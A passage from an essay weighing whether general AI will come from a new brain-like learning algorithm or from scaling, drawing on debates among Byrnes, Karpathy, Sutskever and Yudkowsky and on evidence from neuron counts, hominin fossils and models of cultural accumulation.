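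The critic also cited a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an automated search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied one formula containing at most 104 bits of information, while people had probably written thousands of lines of code around it. The researchers had also made sure the method was among the options. He is right that this search did little of the design work. But the experiment doesn't show what a search could do with far more computing power, the subject of Sutton's lesson.

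Another commenter thought slow progress in this area was a modest reason to expect a fully automated search to need more computation, perhaps 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, but not a reason to expect it to fail. Byrnes himself said that AGI might be only a few more outer searches away, though he doubted it.

### Pre-training as "crappy evolution"

Other researchers compare evolution with pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the internet. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy calls pre-training "this crappy evolution", meaning a practical substitute for it. Evolution equips a newborn zebra to run after its mother within minutes, and pre-training gives a model enough built-in ability to start learning from rewards. Karpathy doesn't think the two processes work alike, though. He says developers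 are building "ghosts" and not animals, because they train models to imitate what people have written.

Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pre-training provides the knowledge itself. The small size of the human genome supports his point. It has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each. Storing one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times as much.

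Karpathy said Patel was right to push back and agreed that genes must encode some learning algorithms. But he thinks that during pre-training, a model both picks up knowledge and forms internal algorithms, such as those for in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the "cognitive core".

People compare the human genome with both a language model's weights and its training code, and its size falls between the two. The 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the genome, while a few thousand lines of training code take up less than a megabyte. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the part that does may be closer in size to the code than these figures suggest.

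Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more doubtful when he spoke to Patel a month later in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He first said, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training". When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever saw some similarity to both. But he said that a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, yet understands what they know more deeply.

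Sutskever also thought evolution might have an advantage over pre-training. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a sign that evolution gave people a built-in sense of whether things are going well, which pre-training may or may not supply.

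Sutton prefers to skip the imitation stage. As Patel summarizes his view, animals make sense of the world from raw experience without labels or language, and AI should do the same. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He is sceptical of language models, though many admirers of his essay *The Bitter Lesson* build them. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

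Karpathy replies that animals don't start from scratch, because evolution has already shaped them, and that much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. Byrnes is closer to Sutton on this point, because he thinks people are born with instincts but no knowledge in the usual sense. If Karpathy is right, a simple learning algorithm would need a lot of built-in ability before it could do what a brain does, and developers would have to find another way to provide it.

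### A sudden rise without the analogy

Karpathy makes a loose comparison with evolution, yet he expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past 250 years. Byrnes rejects the comparison and expects a much more abrupt change.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes replaces natural selection with Ev, an imaginary designer who writes the human brain's learning algorithm 100,000 years ago. She tests her humans in Africa, leaves them alone and comes back in 2025. Their brains still work as she designed them, but they have invented science and video games. Ev stands for AI programmers, and the 100,000 years stand for whatever AI systems do once people leave them running.

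Byrnes attributes the rise to autonomous learning, which he divides into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. He says mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data. Unlike AlphaZero, people also make progress where no rules determine the result, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and they get better at this with practice.

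He thinks Pope's account of culture covers how people pass on ideas but neglects how they select and build on them. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that an AI's progress would depend on how much new data it gathers, because some scientists have always made far more lasting progress per experiment than others. He doesn't accept either that humanity's rise was a one-time step from no science to some science, and he is confident that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years.

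In January 2025, Byrnes thought no publicly available AI could do all three parts to any significant degree. He said a single training run with a better algorithm might change that, but he thought a more gradual transition, perhaps lasting a couple of years, was more likely.

Later that year, Byrnes (2025) revisited an older scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, one he associates especially with Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Byrnes defends an updated version in which the sudden rise comes mainly from a simple, brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. According to Liron Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, and thinks the real threat will come later,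 from AI built on this kind of algorithm.

His reasons follow from his view of learning algorithms. The human brain proves that a powerful one exists. If it works by a few general principles, a small team could find it. Because it would work in every field, ability could rise in all of them at once. A version that lacked one important principle might do nothing impressive, so there could be little warning.

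In a comment on Pope's post, Byrnes had already proposed that a fast takeoff could begin when somebody gets autonomous learning to work reliably in language models or similar systems. He pointed out that AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play in days. Another commenter replied that this was just the standard argument for a fast takeoff, which assumes one sudden, large improvement in algorithms. The commenter argued that autonomous learning would be especially important only if developers ran out of data, because otherwise they would use whichever method taught a model more for the same computing power. The commenter guessed, with little confidence, that switching to autonomous learning would multiply the cost of training by less than 100, and perhaps by only about five.

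Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine having a week to think of a new AI experiment. One option is to read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word. The other is to follow promising leads, reread confusing passages and stop to think. Byrnes thought the second was obviously far better, and the commenter agreed. The commenter also accepted that an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would bring an extremely fast takeoff. At one token per second, 10 trillion tokens of training would be about 317,000 years of experience. But the commenter saw no reason why AI should reach human efficiency all at once.

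This objection seems right. The human brain shows that a better algorithm is possible, but not that anyone will find it all at once. AlphaZero is a weak precedent, because AlphaGo had succeeded more than a year earlier. AlphaZero fits Christiano's distinction between single projects and whole fields, since its own ability rose within days but the best programs had improved more gradually.

Byrnes's case is stronger if the principles of the algorithm are nearly useless until someone combines them. Evolution is some evidence against this, because partial versions of the brain's algorithm must have been useful to some animal. But an AI that could learn only as well as a mouse might have no commercial value, so its developers could still see little sign of progress until they had combined all the principles.

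## Whether the human brain is a new design or a larger primate brain

Byrnes's forecast depends on someone finding a better algorithm, while developers who keep enlarging language models are relying mostly on size. Comparing human brains with ape brains gives some evidence about which matters more. If human brains differ from ape brains mainly in size, enlarging an existing AI design may be enough to reach general intelligence. If a few design changes made most of the difference, one discovery could matter as much in AI. Progress from size would be easier to foresee, because developers can plan a larger model years ahead and see what each increase brings, but they can't plan when a discovery will happen.

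### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports that her laboratory asked senior colleagues about these figures in 2007, and none could name an original source.

Her laboratory had developed a way to count the cells. Researchers divide a preserved brain into regions and grind each one into a liquid, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a few small samples gives an estimate for the whole region. A stain that attaches to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons.

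The laboratory counted the cells in the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives the range for neurons as 79 to 95 billion.

To find out whether this number is unusual, the researchers compared it with the pattern in other primates. *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) found that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 11 times larger. In rodents, a tenfold increase in neurons goes with a 35-fold increase in brain size, because the neurons also get bigger. *Cellular Scaling Rules for the Brains of an Extended Number of Primate Species* (Gabi, Collins and colleagues, 2010) added five species to the original six and found that they fit the same pattern, as did humans.

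The table compares the human counts with the predictions for a rodent and a primate whose brains weigh 1.5 kg. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is essential for language and planning. The cerebellum, at the back, helps control movement and contributes to thought.

| Neurons, in billions | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
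| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain has 92% of the neurons predicted for a primate brain of its size. The cortex fits less well, with 16 billion neurons instead of the predicted 25 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, but it is 36% lower. Some error is unsurprising, since the rule comes from monkeys and smaller primates, whose brains are much smaller than ours. The shortfall is evidence against the idea that evolution packed extra neurons into the human cortex.

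The evidence for apes is less direct. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel uses the primate rule to predict 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, which would give humans about 3.1 times as many neurons as chimpanzees. For the cortex alone, Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* quotes her figures of 16 billion for humans and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees, a ratio of 2.3 to 2.7.

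The whole-brain ratio mostly reflects the difference in brain size, so it can't show independently that ape brains follow the rule. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) provide better evidence in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*. They counted cells in ape cerebellums, and the sizes the rule predicted from those counts matched the real brains.

### What three times as many neurons can explain

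Herculano-Houzel suggests that the human advantage may come simply from having so many neurons. She points out that a capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than a capybara, a giant rodent, but more than twice as many neurons and far more flexible behaviour.

However, by her own figures, gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, which is close to the ratio between humans and gorillas. That increase did not give gorillas anything like science. She replies that neurons work in combination, so ability could rise exponentially with their number, or jump when the number passes some threshold. That is possible, but counting neurons cannot test how ability depends on their number.

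Suzana Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal. Her laboratory later counted about 257 billion in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number, which is a problem for the simplest version of her view, that the total number of neurons explains human cognitive ability. But nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum and only about 5.6 billion were in the cortex, so the number of cortical neurons could still be the explanation.

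Whales may be a problem for that explanation too. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by estimates from thin slices of tissue, some whales and dolphins have more cortical neurons than the 16 billion in humans. But counts of neurons in dissolved brains from related hoofed animals suggest that even the largest whale brains should have no more than a few billion.

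A large-brained animal might also lack technology because of its body. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky about what animal brains imply for AI, Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasts, argued that intelligence brings less benefit to an animal without hands. He cited claims that the correlation between IQ and job success is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual work. If the equivalent figure for elephants or orcas were 0.1 or 0.05, he said, greater intelligence would bring them 4 to 10 times less benefit in survival and offspring. The animal figures are guesses, but the argument is a good reason not to treat technology as a direct measure of what a brain can do.

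### Genes, wiring and childhood

Humans have several genes that chimpanzees lack or have only in a form that doesn't work. The best-studied is ARHGAP11B, which arose when part of an older gene was copied in the human line after its split from chimpanzees. When researchers added it to mouse embryos, the embryos developed more of the cells that produce cortical neurons, and parts of the normally smooth mouse cortex sometimes folded. When another team added it to marmosets, which are small monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex.

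The NOTCH2NL genes delay the point at which stem cells turn into neurons, so the stem cells divide more times first and produce more neurons. When researchers deleted these genes from human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, the cells matured too early and the tissue stayed smaller. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) similarly attributes the growth of monkey, ape and human brains mainly to an increase in the number of copies of a different stretch of DNA.

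These genes are new, but their main known effect is to produce more neurons of the usual kinds. The closest counterpart in AI would be a technique that lets developers train a much larger network of the same design. Experiments on tissue and fetuses also can't show how an adult brain would have thought. A better candidate for a change of design is SRGAP2C, another gene found only in humans. In mice, it gives neurons more connections and makes those connections mature more slowly.

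Anatomists have found differences in wiring too. In *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole sets humans apart from great apes*, Semendeferi et al. (2011) compared humans with apes and inferred that the human line evolved more and wider minicolumns, the narrow vertical groups of cortical neurons. The human frontal lobe also has more space for connections between neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. This is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's finding that the prefrontal region has the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates, because neurons can be connected differently even when their share is the same.

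*Gorillas Agree*, a Scientific American article, argues that strong connections between the frontal cortex and the cerebellum are an overlooked human feature. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005) reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that reorganization of the brain mattered at least as much as its size. It also describes large spindle-shaped neurons that researchers then thought only apes and humans had. Biologists have since found these neurons in whales and elephants, so they are less likely to explain human abilities.

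Some changes in wiring come with size. Herculano-Houzel estimates that in primates, the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections rises with the total number raised to the power of 0.841. If the human cortex has 2.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, about 2.2 times as many would have long-range connections, so their share would fall by around 14%. This fall follows from the rule for all primates, though an anatomist might mistake it for a new design. To show that humans have a new design, researchers need to find differences that growth alone would not produce.

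The length of childhood is similarly hard to classify. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* argues that the human brain got its size and structure mainly by continuing to grow at a fetal rate into early infancy, after changes in how a few genes were regulated. The human brain also takes longer to mature, which gives experience more time to shape it. The insulation around its nerve fibres keeps developing well into the twenties, whereas in chimpanzees it is largely complete by sexual maturity.

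In AI terms, a longer childhood is more like a longer training run than a new architecture. But long childhoods may not have evolved to help people learn. Isler and van Schaik point out in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that larger brains can help animals survive longer, and that slower development may simply follow from a longer life.

### Whether brain size jumped

A sudden jump in brain size would make one decisive genetic change more plausible. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues looked for such a jump in 285 fossil skulls (*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, 2024). The fossils' dates, body weights and family relationships are uncertain, so the researchers repeated their analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees.

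They found that within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains for their body weight. After accounting for this trend and for body weight, they found no further trend from one species to the next. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict brain size either. Brains therefore seem to have grown gradually within each species, without a burst when a new one appeared. Growth was faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) also found that brain growth relative to body size sped up.

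*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) disagrees about how steadily brains grew. It finds a fourfold increase over seven million years, from about 350 cm³ to an average of 1,499 cm³ in late Stone Age *Homo sapiens*, but also repeated periods without growth, both within regions and across the Old World. It argues that competition within species should have produced a smoother rise. Püschel and colleagues have stronger evidence on the overall trend because they separated growth within species from differences between species. But many fossil species are known from only a few skulls, so short pauses or bursts would be easy to miss.

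Neither pattern includes a jump in brain size that could explain science. If today's average is 1,350 cm³, brains have shrunk by about 10% since the late Stone Age, while human knowledge has grown enormously. A skull records only the size and outer shape of a brain, so an important change in wiring could have happened during gradual growth without showing in the fossils.

Neanderthals show that a human-sized brain was not enough to produce civilization. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas estimated from skulls that Neanderthals and a related species had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the modern human range. Neanderthals made complex tools and used fire, but they died out about 40,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. Their brains may have worked less well than ours. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) notes that Neanderthals and modern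 humans evolved their high ratios of brain size to body size by different routes. But *Homo sapiens* hadn't farmed by then either, and Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so their tools are poor evidence of what their brains could have done in a larger society.

*Homo naledi*, a species from South Africa, had a brain volume of 465 to 610 cm³, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). That is less than half of ours, although the species lived at the same time as Neanderthals and perhaps the first *Homo sapiens*. Some researchers say it buried its dead, but others dispute the evidence.

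The case for a difference in brain design is clearer in *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores. It apparently made sophisticated stone tools with a brain of about 430 cm³, close to the size of a chimpanzee's. If so, something besides brain size distinguished its abilities from a chimpanzee's, though the difference could have been partly in its hands or in what it learned from others.

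### Sutskever's brain-to-body plot

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver in December 2024, Sutskever said that pre-training as developers knew it would end, because computing power kept growing but there was only one internet to supply the data. To suggest what might come next, he showed a plot of mammals' brain mass against their body mass, with a steeper line for hominids than for other mammals. He took this as a precedent, a case of biology finding a different way to scale. He said that AI researchers had so far scaled the first thing they had learned how to scale, and that they would find other things to scale.

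Both axes of the plot were logarithmic, so a straight line means that

brain mass = *a* × (body mass)^*b*

where *b* is the slope and *a* sets the height of the line. With a slope of 0.75, roughly the traditional figure for mammals, an animal ten times heavier has a brain 5.6 times heavier. For hominids, suppose that *Australopithecus* weighed 40 kg and had a brain of 450 cm³, and that *Homo sapiens* weighs 60 kg and has one of 1,350 cm³. The slope between them is ln(3)/ln(1.5), or about 2.7.

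This steep line joins species that lived millions of years apart. Püschel and colleagues found that within a hominid species, later individuals had noticeably larger brains, but heavier individuals did not. The slope therefore reflects a long period in which brains grew much faster than bodies. It doesn't show that hominids had a special relationship between body mass and brain size.

Lines for other animals also depend on which species researchers include. Compared with primates in general, including great apes, humans have a brain about three times larger than expected. But when Herculano-Houzel drew the line through her sample of monkeys and smaller primates, the human brain was within 10% of the expected size. She suggests that great apes are the exception, because they evolved unusually large bodies. In another 2024 study, of about 1,500 mammal species, Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and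 Robert Barton, three of Püschel's co-authors, reported that the relationship between brain and body size is a curve rather than a straight line, with brain size rising less and less steeply in heavier animals. They also found that brain size relative to body size had changed unusually fast in the human lineage.

Sutskever is right that hominids departed from the usual mammal trend in brain mass relative to body mass, but the plot doesn't show that a new brain design caused this. Body mass also has no obvious counterpart in AI models. If we plot the number of neurons against brain mass instead, humans lie close to the ordinary primate line. This suggests that the human brain is an enlarged version of the existing primate design, which makes it a better precedent for scaling AI models further than for replacing scaling with another approach.

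### Yudkowsky's two statements

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic". Later in the same report, he says that human brains look like "scaled-up chimpanzee brains", with a larger prefrontal cortex and "any number of neural tweaks". (Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that the prefrontal cortex grew only in proportion to the rest.)

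The statements are consistent if the tweaks greatly changed how the brain processes information without changing its large-scale anatomy, just as two computers with the same chips can run very different programs. But in that case, the anatomical resemblance between human and other primate brains is weak evidence that their algorithms are similar.

Yudkowsky explains the resemblance by noting that mutations that depend on one another have to spread in sequence. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 2,600 generations to spread, so the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees allow roughly 100 such steps in a row, or nearly 300 if each had a 3% advantage. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the next mutation can start to spread before the last one has reached everybody. Even so, evolution had time for many adjustments but probably not for a complicated new organ.

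His evidence that the algorithms mattered most is weaker. He cites the long time evolution took to get from *Australopithecus* to humans, but this assumes that our ancestors could find enough food to support larger brains. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans added to an orangutan-sized ancestral brain would use about 360. She doubts that great apes could find that much extra food on their usual diet. Isler and van Schaik likewise argue that differences in primates' ability to meet the brain's energy needs explain most of the variation in their relative brain size. Brains could therefore have grown slowly because food was scarce, even if size alone would have made them much more capable.

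Yudkowsky also says that a larger brain gains more from a better algorithm, just as better algorithms make extra neurons more useful. If so, the human advantage can't be divided into fixed shares for size and algorithms. He thinks an AI might likewise start to improve itself rapidly after its developers just added much more computing power to an existing design, but he sees little way to estimate how likely this is.

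The similarity between human and ape brains makes it less likely that humans needed a wholly new learning algorithm, which Ruthenis's argument might suggest they did. The similarity is much less of a problem for Byrnes, because the algorithm he wants researchers to find could be far older than humans, with apes already using a smaller version. If AI developers found such an algorithm, they could triple its size in months, since diet would not limit its growth as it did the brain's.

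## How and when human knowledge began to accumulate

If the human brain is mainly a larger primate brain, much of the human advantage may come from what people learn from one another. Both sides of the debate accept that brains and shared knowledge matter, but they disagree about whether humans gained their advantage because individuals could solve problems that no ape could, or because groups retained what their members had worked out.

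The answer depends partly on whether accumulation has a threshold, as Cannell suggested. If it does, a small improvement in brains could have had enormous effects.

### Apes and two-year-olds on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The children should have led by a similar margin on every task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from others.

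Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as judging which of two amounts is larger, and six were social. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks. Guessing would have been right a third or half of the time on many of them.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
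| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Pointing to where a reward is hidden | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children beat the chimpanzees on four physical tasks, lost to them on three and did about equally well on the other three. The children did better on every social task except pointing. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved specialized skills for exchanging knowledge in groups.

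But the averages depend heavily on two tasks. Without the copying task, the children's social lead over chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Without the stick task, on which each participant had a single try, the tie on physical tasks becomes a lead of about 5 points for the children. The children also did better on the other three tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Humans would then differ from chimpanzees in how individuals reason, and better social learning would be only one result of that difference.

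The experimenters were all human, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that the experimenter's species mattered, and that their apes had grown up in close contact with people. The children had been talking for about a year, so culture had already influenced them.

Tests of two-year-olds also can't show why adults are so much more capable than apes. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them on physical tasks at a quarter of their age and with brains that were still growing. Planning and abstract reasoning develop much later, and they might come from schooling, brain maturation or both. Testing adults wouldn't separate these causes because adults have had decades of culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child raised outside any culture would develop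 few distinctively human skills, but nobody can ethically run that experiment.

### How many learners a skill needs

Copying well helps only if somebody nearby has something worth copying. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how a group's skill at a task like making nets changes from one generation to the next. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

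Two numbers describe the copying. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results are spread. With the probability distribution that Henrich uses, the best person in the group is on average β ln *N* above the group's mean, so learners gain that much by choosing the best person to copy. They then lose an average of α − 0.577β through imperfect copying. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

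change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows when this is above zero, which requires ln *N* to be more than α/β − 0.577. The number of learners at which growth begins is therefore

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table shows the threshold for three ratios, and what would happen to each skill in a group of 400 learners:

| α/β | Learners needed for growth | Change per generation with 400 learners |
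|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | Gain of 0.57β |
| 7 | 616 | Loss of 0.43β |
| 8 | 1,674 | Loss of 1.43β |

A group of 400 would gradually lose a skill with a ratio of 7. If its members reduced α by a seventh, the ratio would fall to 6 and the group would start to improve at the skill. A slightly better memory or a little more patience with pupils might be enough. A wider spread of results also helps, because a group whose members make different mistakes is more likely to make one that happens to improve the skill.

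Crossing the threshold turns decline into growth, but growth just above the threshold is close to zero, and doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β per generation. Under this model, our ancestors could have crossed the threshold and then improved too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

### Tasmania and its critics

Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which people reached on foot about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared.

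Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners of any one craft. By his formula, a group of that size would lose skills with an α/β ratio above about 7.3 and keep or improve the easier ones. This broadly fits the archaeological record, since stone tools there became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished. But nobody had measured α or β for any of these crafts, so the model can account for almost any loss if we assume the skill was hard enough.

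Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich discusses proposals that seals and seabirds were better food than fish, and that grease on the skin kept people warmer than clothes. He answers with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where people in a similar or harsher climate also hunted seals but still used fishing nets, bows and sewn clothing. They had a larger population and kept in touch with groups to the north, as his explanation requires. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that such tools are useless on cold coasts, though the two places could differ in many other ways. The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is also disputed, because the fish bones at their sites might have come from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on that evidence.

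Others doubt that people usually learn from the most skilled person. Some studies of small societies attribute 70 to 80% of craft learning to parents, while others put the figure near 5%. Henrich finds that learning from parents slows change without moving the threshold. But his formula gives no change when everyone copies a parent, which is right only if children lose no skill on average by doing so. If they lose as much as other learners, the threshold could rise. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs 616 learners who copy the best person, so if only a quarter of the group did so, the group would need about 2,500 people.

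*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* attributes the difficulty of passing on a skill to its complexity, which it defines as how closely the skill's parts depend on one another. Striking a flake in the earliest stone industry involved four nested levels of action, and the late handaxe makers' method involved six. When the parts depend on one another, one mistake can ruin the result, so skill may not rise and fall smoothly the way it does in Henrich's model. Some archaeologists also reject population size as an explanation for the Tasmanian losses and for the new kinds of tools that appeared in the later Stone Age.

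The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence for a population threshold. The more general claim, that a small improvement in copying can turn decline into growth, doesn't depend on what happened there.

### Brains and culture driving each other

Henrich's model treats human abilities as fixed. He later worked with Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues on *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), which describes a simulation in which brains also evolve. The hypothesis is that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. Knowledge helps animals survive, so it supports larger brains and larger groups. Larger groups have more knowledge to pass on, which favours still larger brains and a longer period of learning before adulthood.

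The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals and runs for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since our line split from chimpanzees. Each animal inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn from others or alone. Brain size limits how much it can know. An animal with no knowledge has a 25% risk of dying before reproducing if its brain is size 50, and is certain to die before reproducing if its brain is size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk. Muthukrishna and colleagues call a group's culture cumulative if an animal with an average brain would have less than one chance in 1,000 of reaching the group's average level of knowledge by learning alone.

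Most simulated species never reach a take-off, which requires very accurate copying. When the animals start out learning from one another, cumulative culture evolves under a wide range of settings once copying is more than about 85% accurate. When they start out learning alone, which is more realistic, accuracy has to be close to 100%. The animals also have to be fairly good at learning on their own, since one of them must first discover something worth copying, but not so good that copying brings no advantage. Knowledge also has to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain.

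Fourth, take-off was most common when knowledge gave only a slight advantage in reproduction. If the most knowledgeable animals have nearly all the young, brains grow quickly at first, but the population loses the variation it needs to switch to social learning and often dies out.

These conditions may answer Kulveit's question of why no other species evolved to pass on far more of what it learned. Copying is useless when nobody knows much, so animals that learn alone outcompete the copiers before knowledge can build up. A species has to get through this stage before accumulated knowledge makes better copying an advantage.

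The simulation fits real primates only roughly. Among its social learners, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the learning period is only 0.17, compared with 0.61 between brain size and the juvenile period in primates, although the two periods aren't quite the same. The simulation also can't test whether larger brains hold more knowledge, because Muthukrishna and colleagues assume that they do. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports a similar feedback loop in a separate simulation. The loop arose most readily when animals copied some behaviours that helped the individual and others that helped the group. The two simulations show that the loop could work, but not that it drove human evolution.

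Muthukrishna and colleagues also assume that a larger brain makes an animal better at learning alone. In their account, culture and individual ability rise together.

### When tools became too complicated to invent alone

Stone tools give some idea of when knowledge began to accumulate. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in 62 toolmaking methods from 57 sites. To estimate what toolmakers could manage without accumulated knowledge, they used chimpanzee tools, stones that beginners had worked and stones that experimenters had flaked at random, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

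| Period | Steps in making a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | Up to 7 |
| From about 600,000 years ago | Up to 18 |

Paige and Perreault infer that cumulative culture began around the start of the last period, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a similar range, 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. It cites experiments indicating that many tools from this time would be difficult or impossible for people today to learn to make alone or just by watching. Toolmakers had also begun to fix stone points to wooden shafts, which meant preparing several parts before assembling them.

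Accumulation may have begun earlier in crafts that left few traces, such as woodworking or preparing plants. Toolmaking itself is far older. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the dates of known sites to estimate that hominins started flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, well before the oldest known tools were made.

Early hominins seem to have kept the skill of making stone tools once they had it. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) searched the dates of African sites from the Oldowan, the first widespread stone industry, and found no gaps long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make tools. Toolmakers who often reinvented such simple methods would have left a similar record, so the result doesn't prove an unbroken line of teaching. But if the knowledge did pass down without a break, hominins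 kept a useful skill for more than a million years while hardly improving it, which would make retaining knowledge a separate achievement from building on it.

These dates are hard to reconcile with any account in which one event explains everything. Brains had more than doubled in size by 600,000 years ago, so the accumulation visible in stone tools came too late to have caused most of that growth, though simpler forms of social learning could still have contributed. Farming began about 588,000 years later. This delay adds to the timing problem with Pope's speed estimate, but Henrich's model allows for it because progress just above the threshold is very slow.

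### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can copy

Two experiments published in March 2024 cast doubt on the view, held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out for themselves. In one, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees a puzzle box that needed several actions in the right order. None of the 66 animals solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open the box.

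That is better than the 10% chimpanzees scored on the copying task in 2007. The tests aren't directly comparable, because these animals could watch other chimpanzees and already knew the box, while those in 2007 had three trials with a human demonstrator. But the difference in results suggests that a short test can underestimate what apes can copy.

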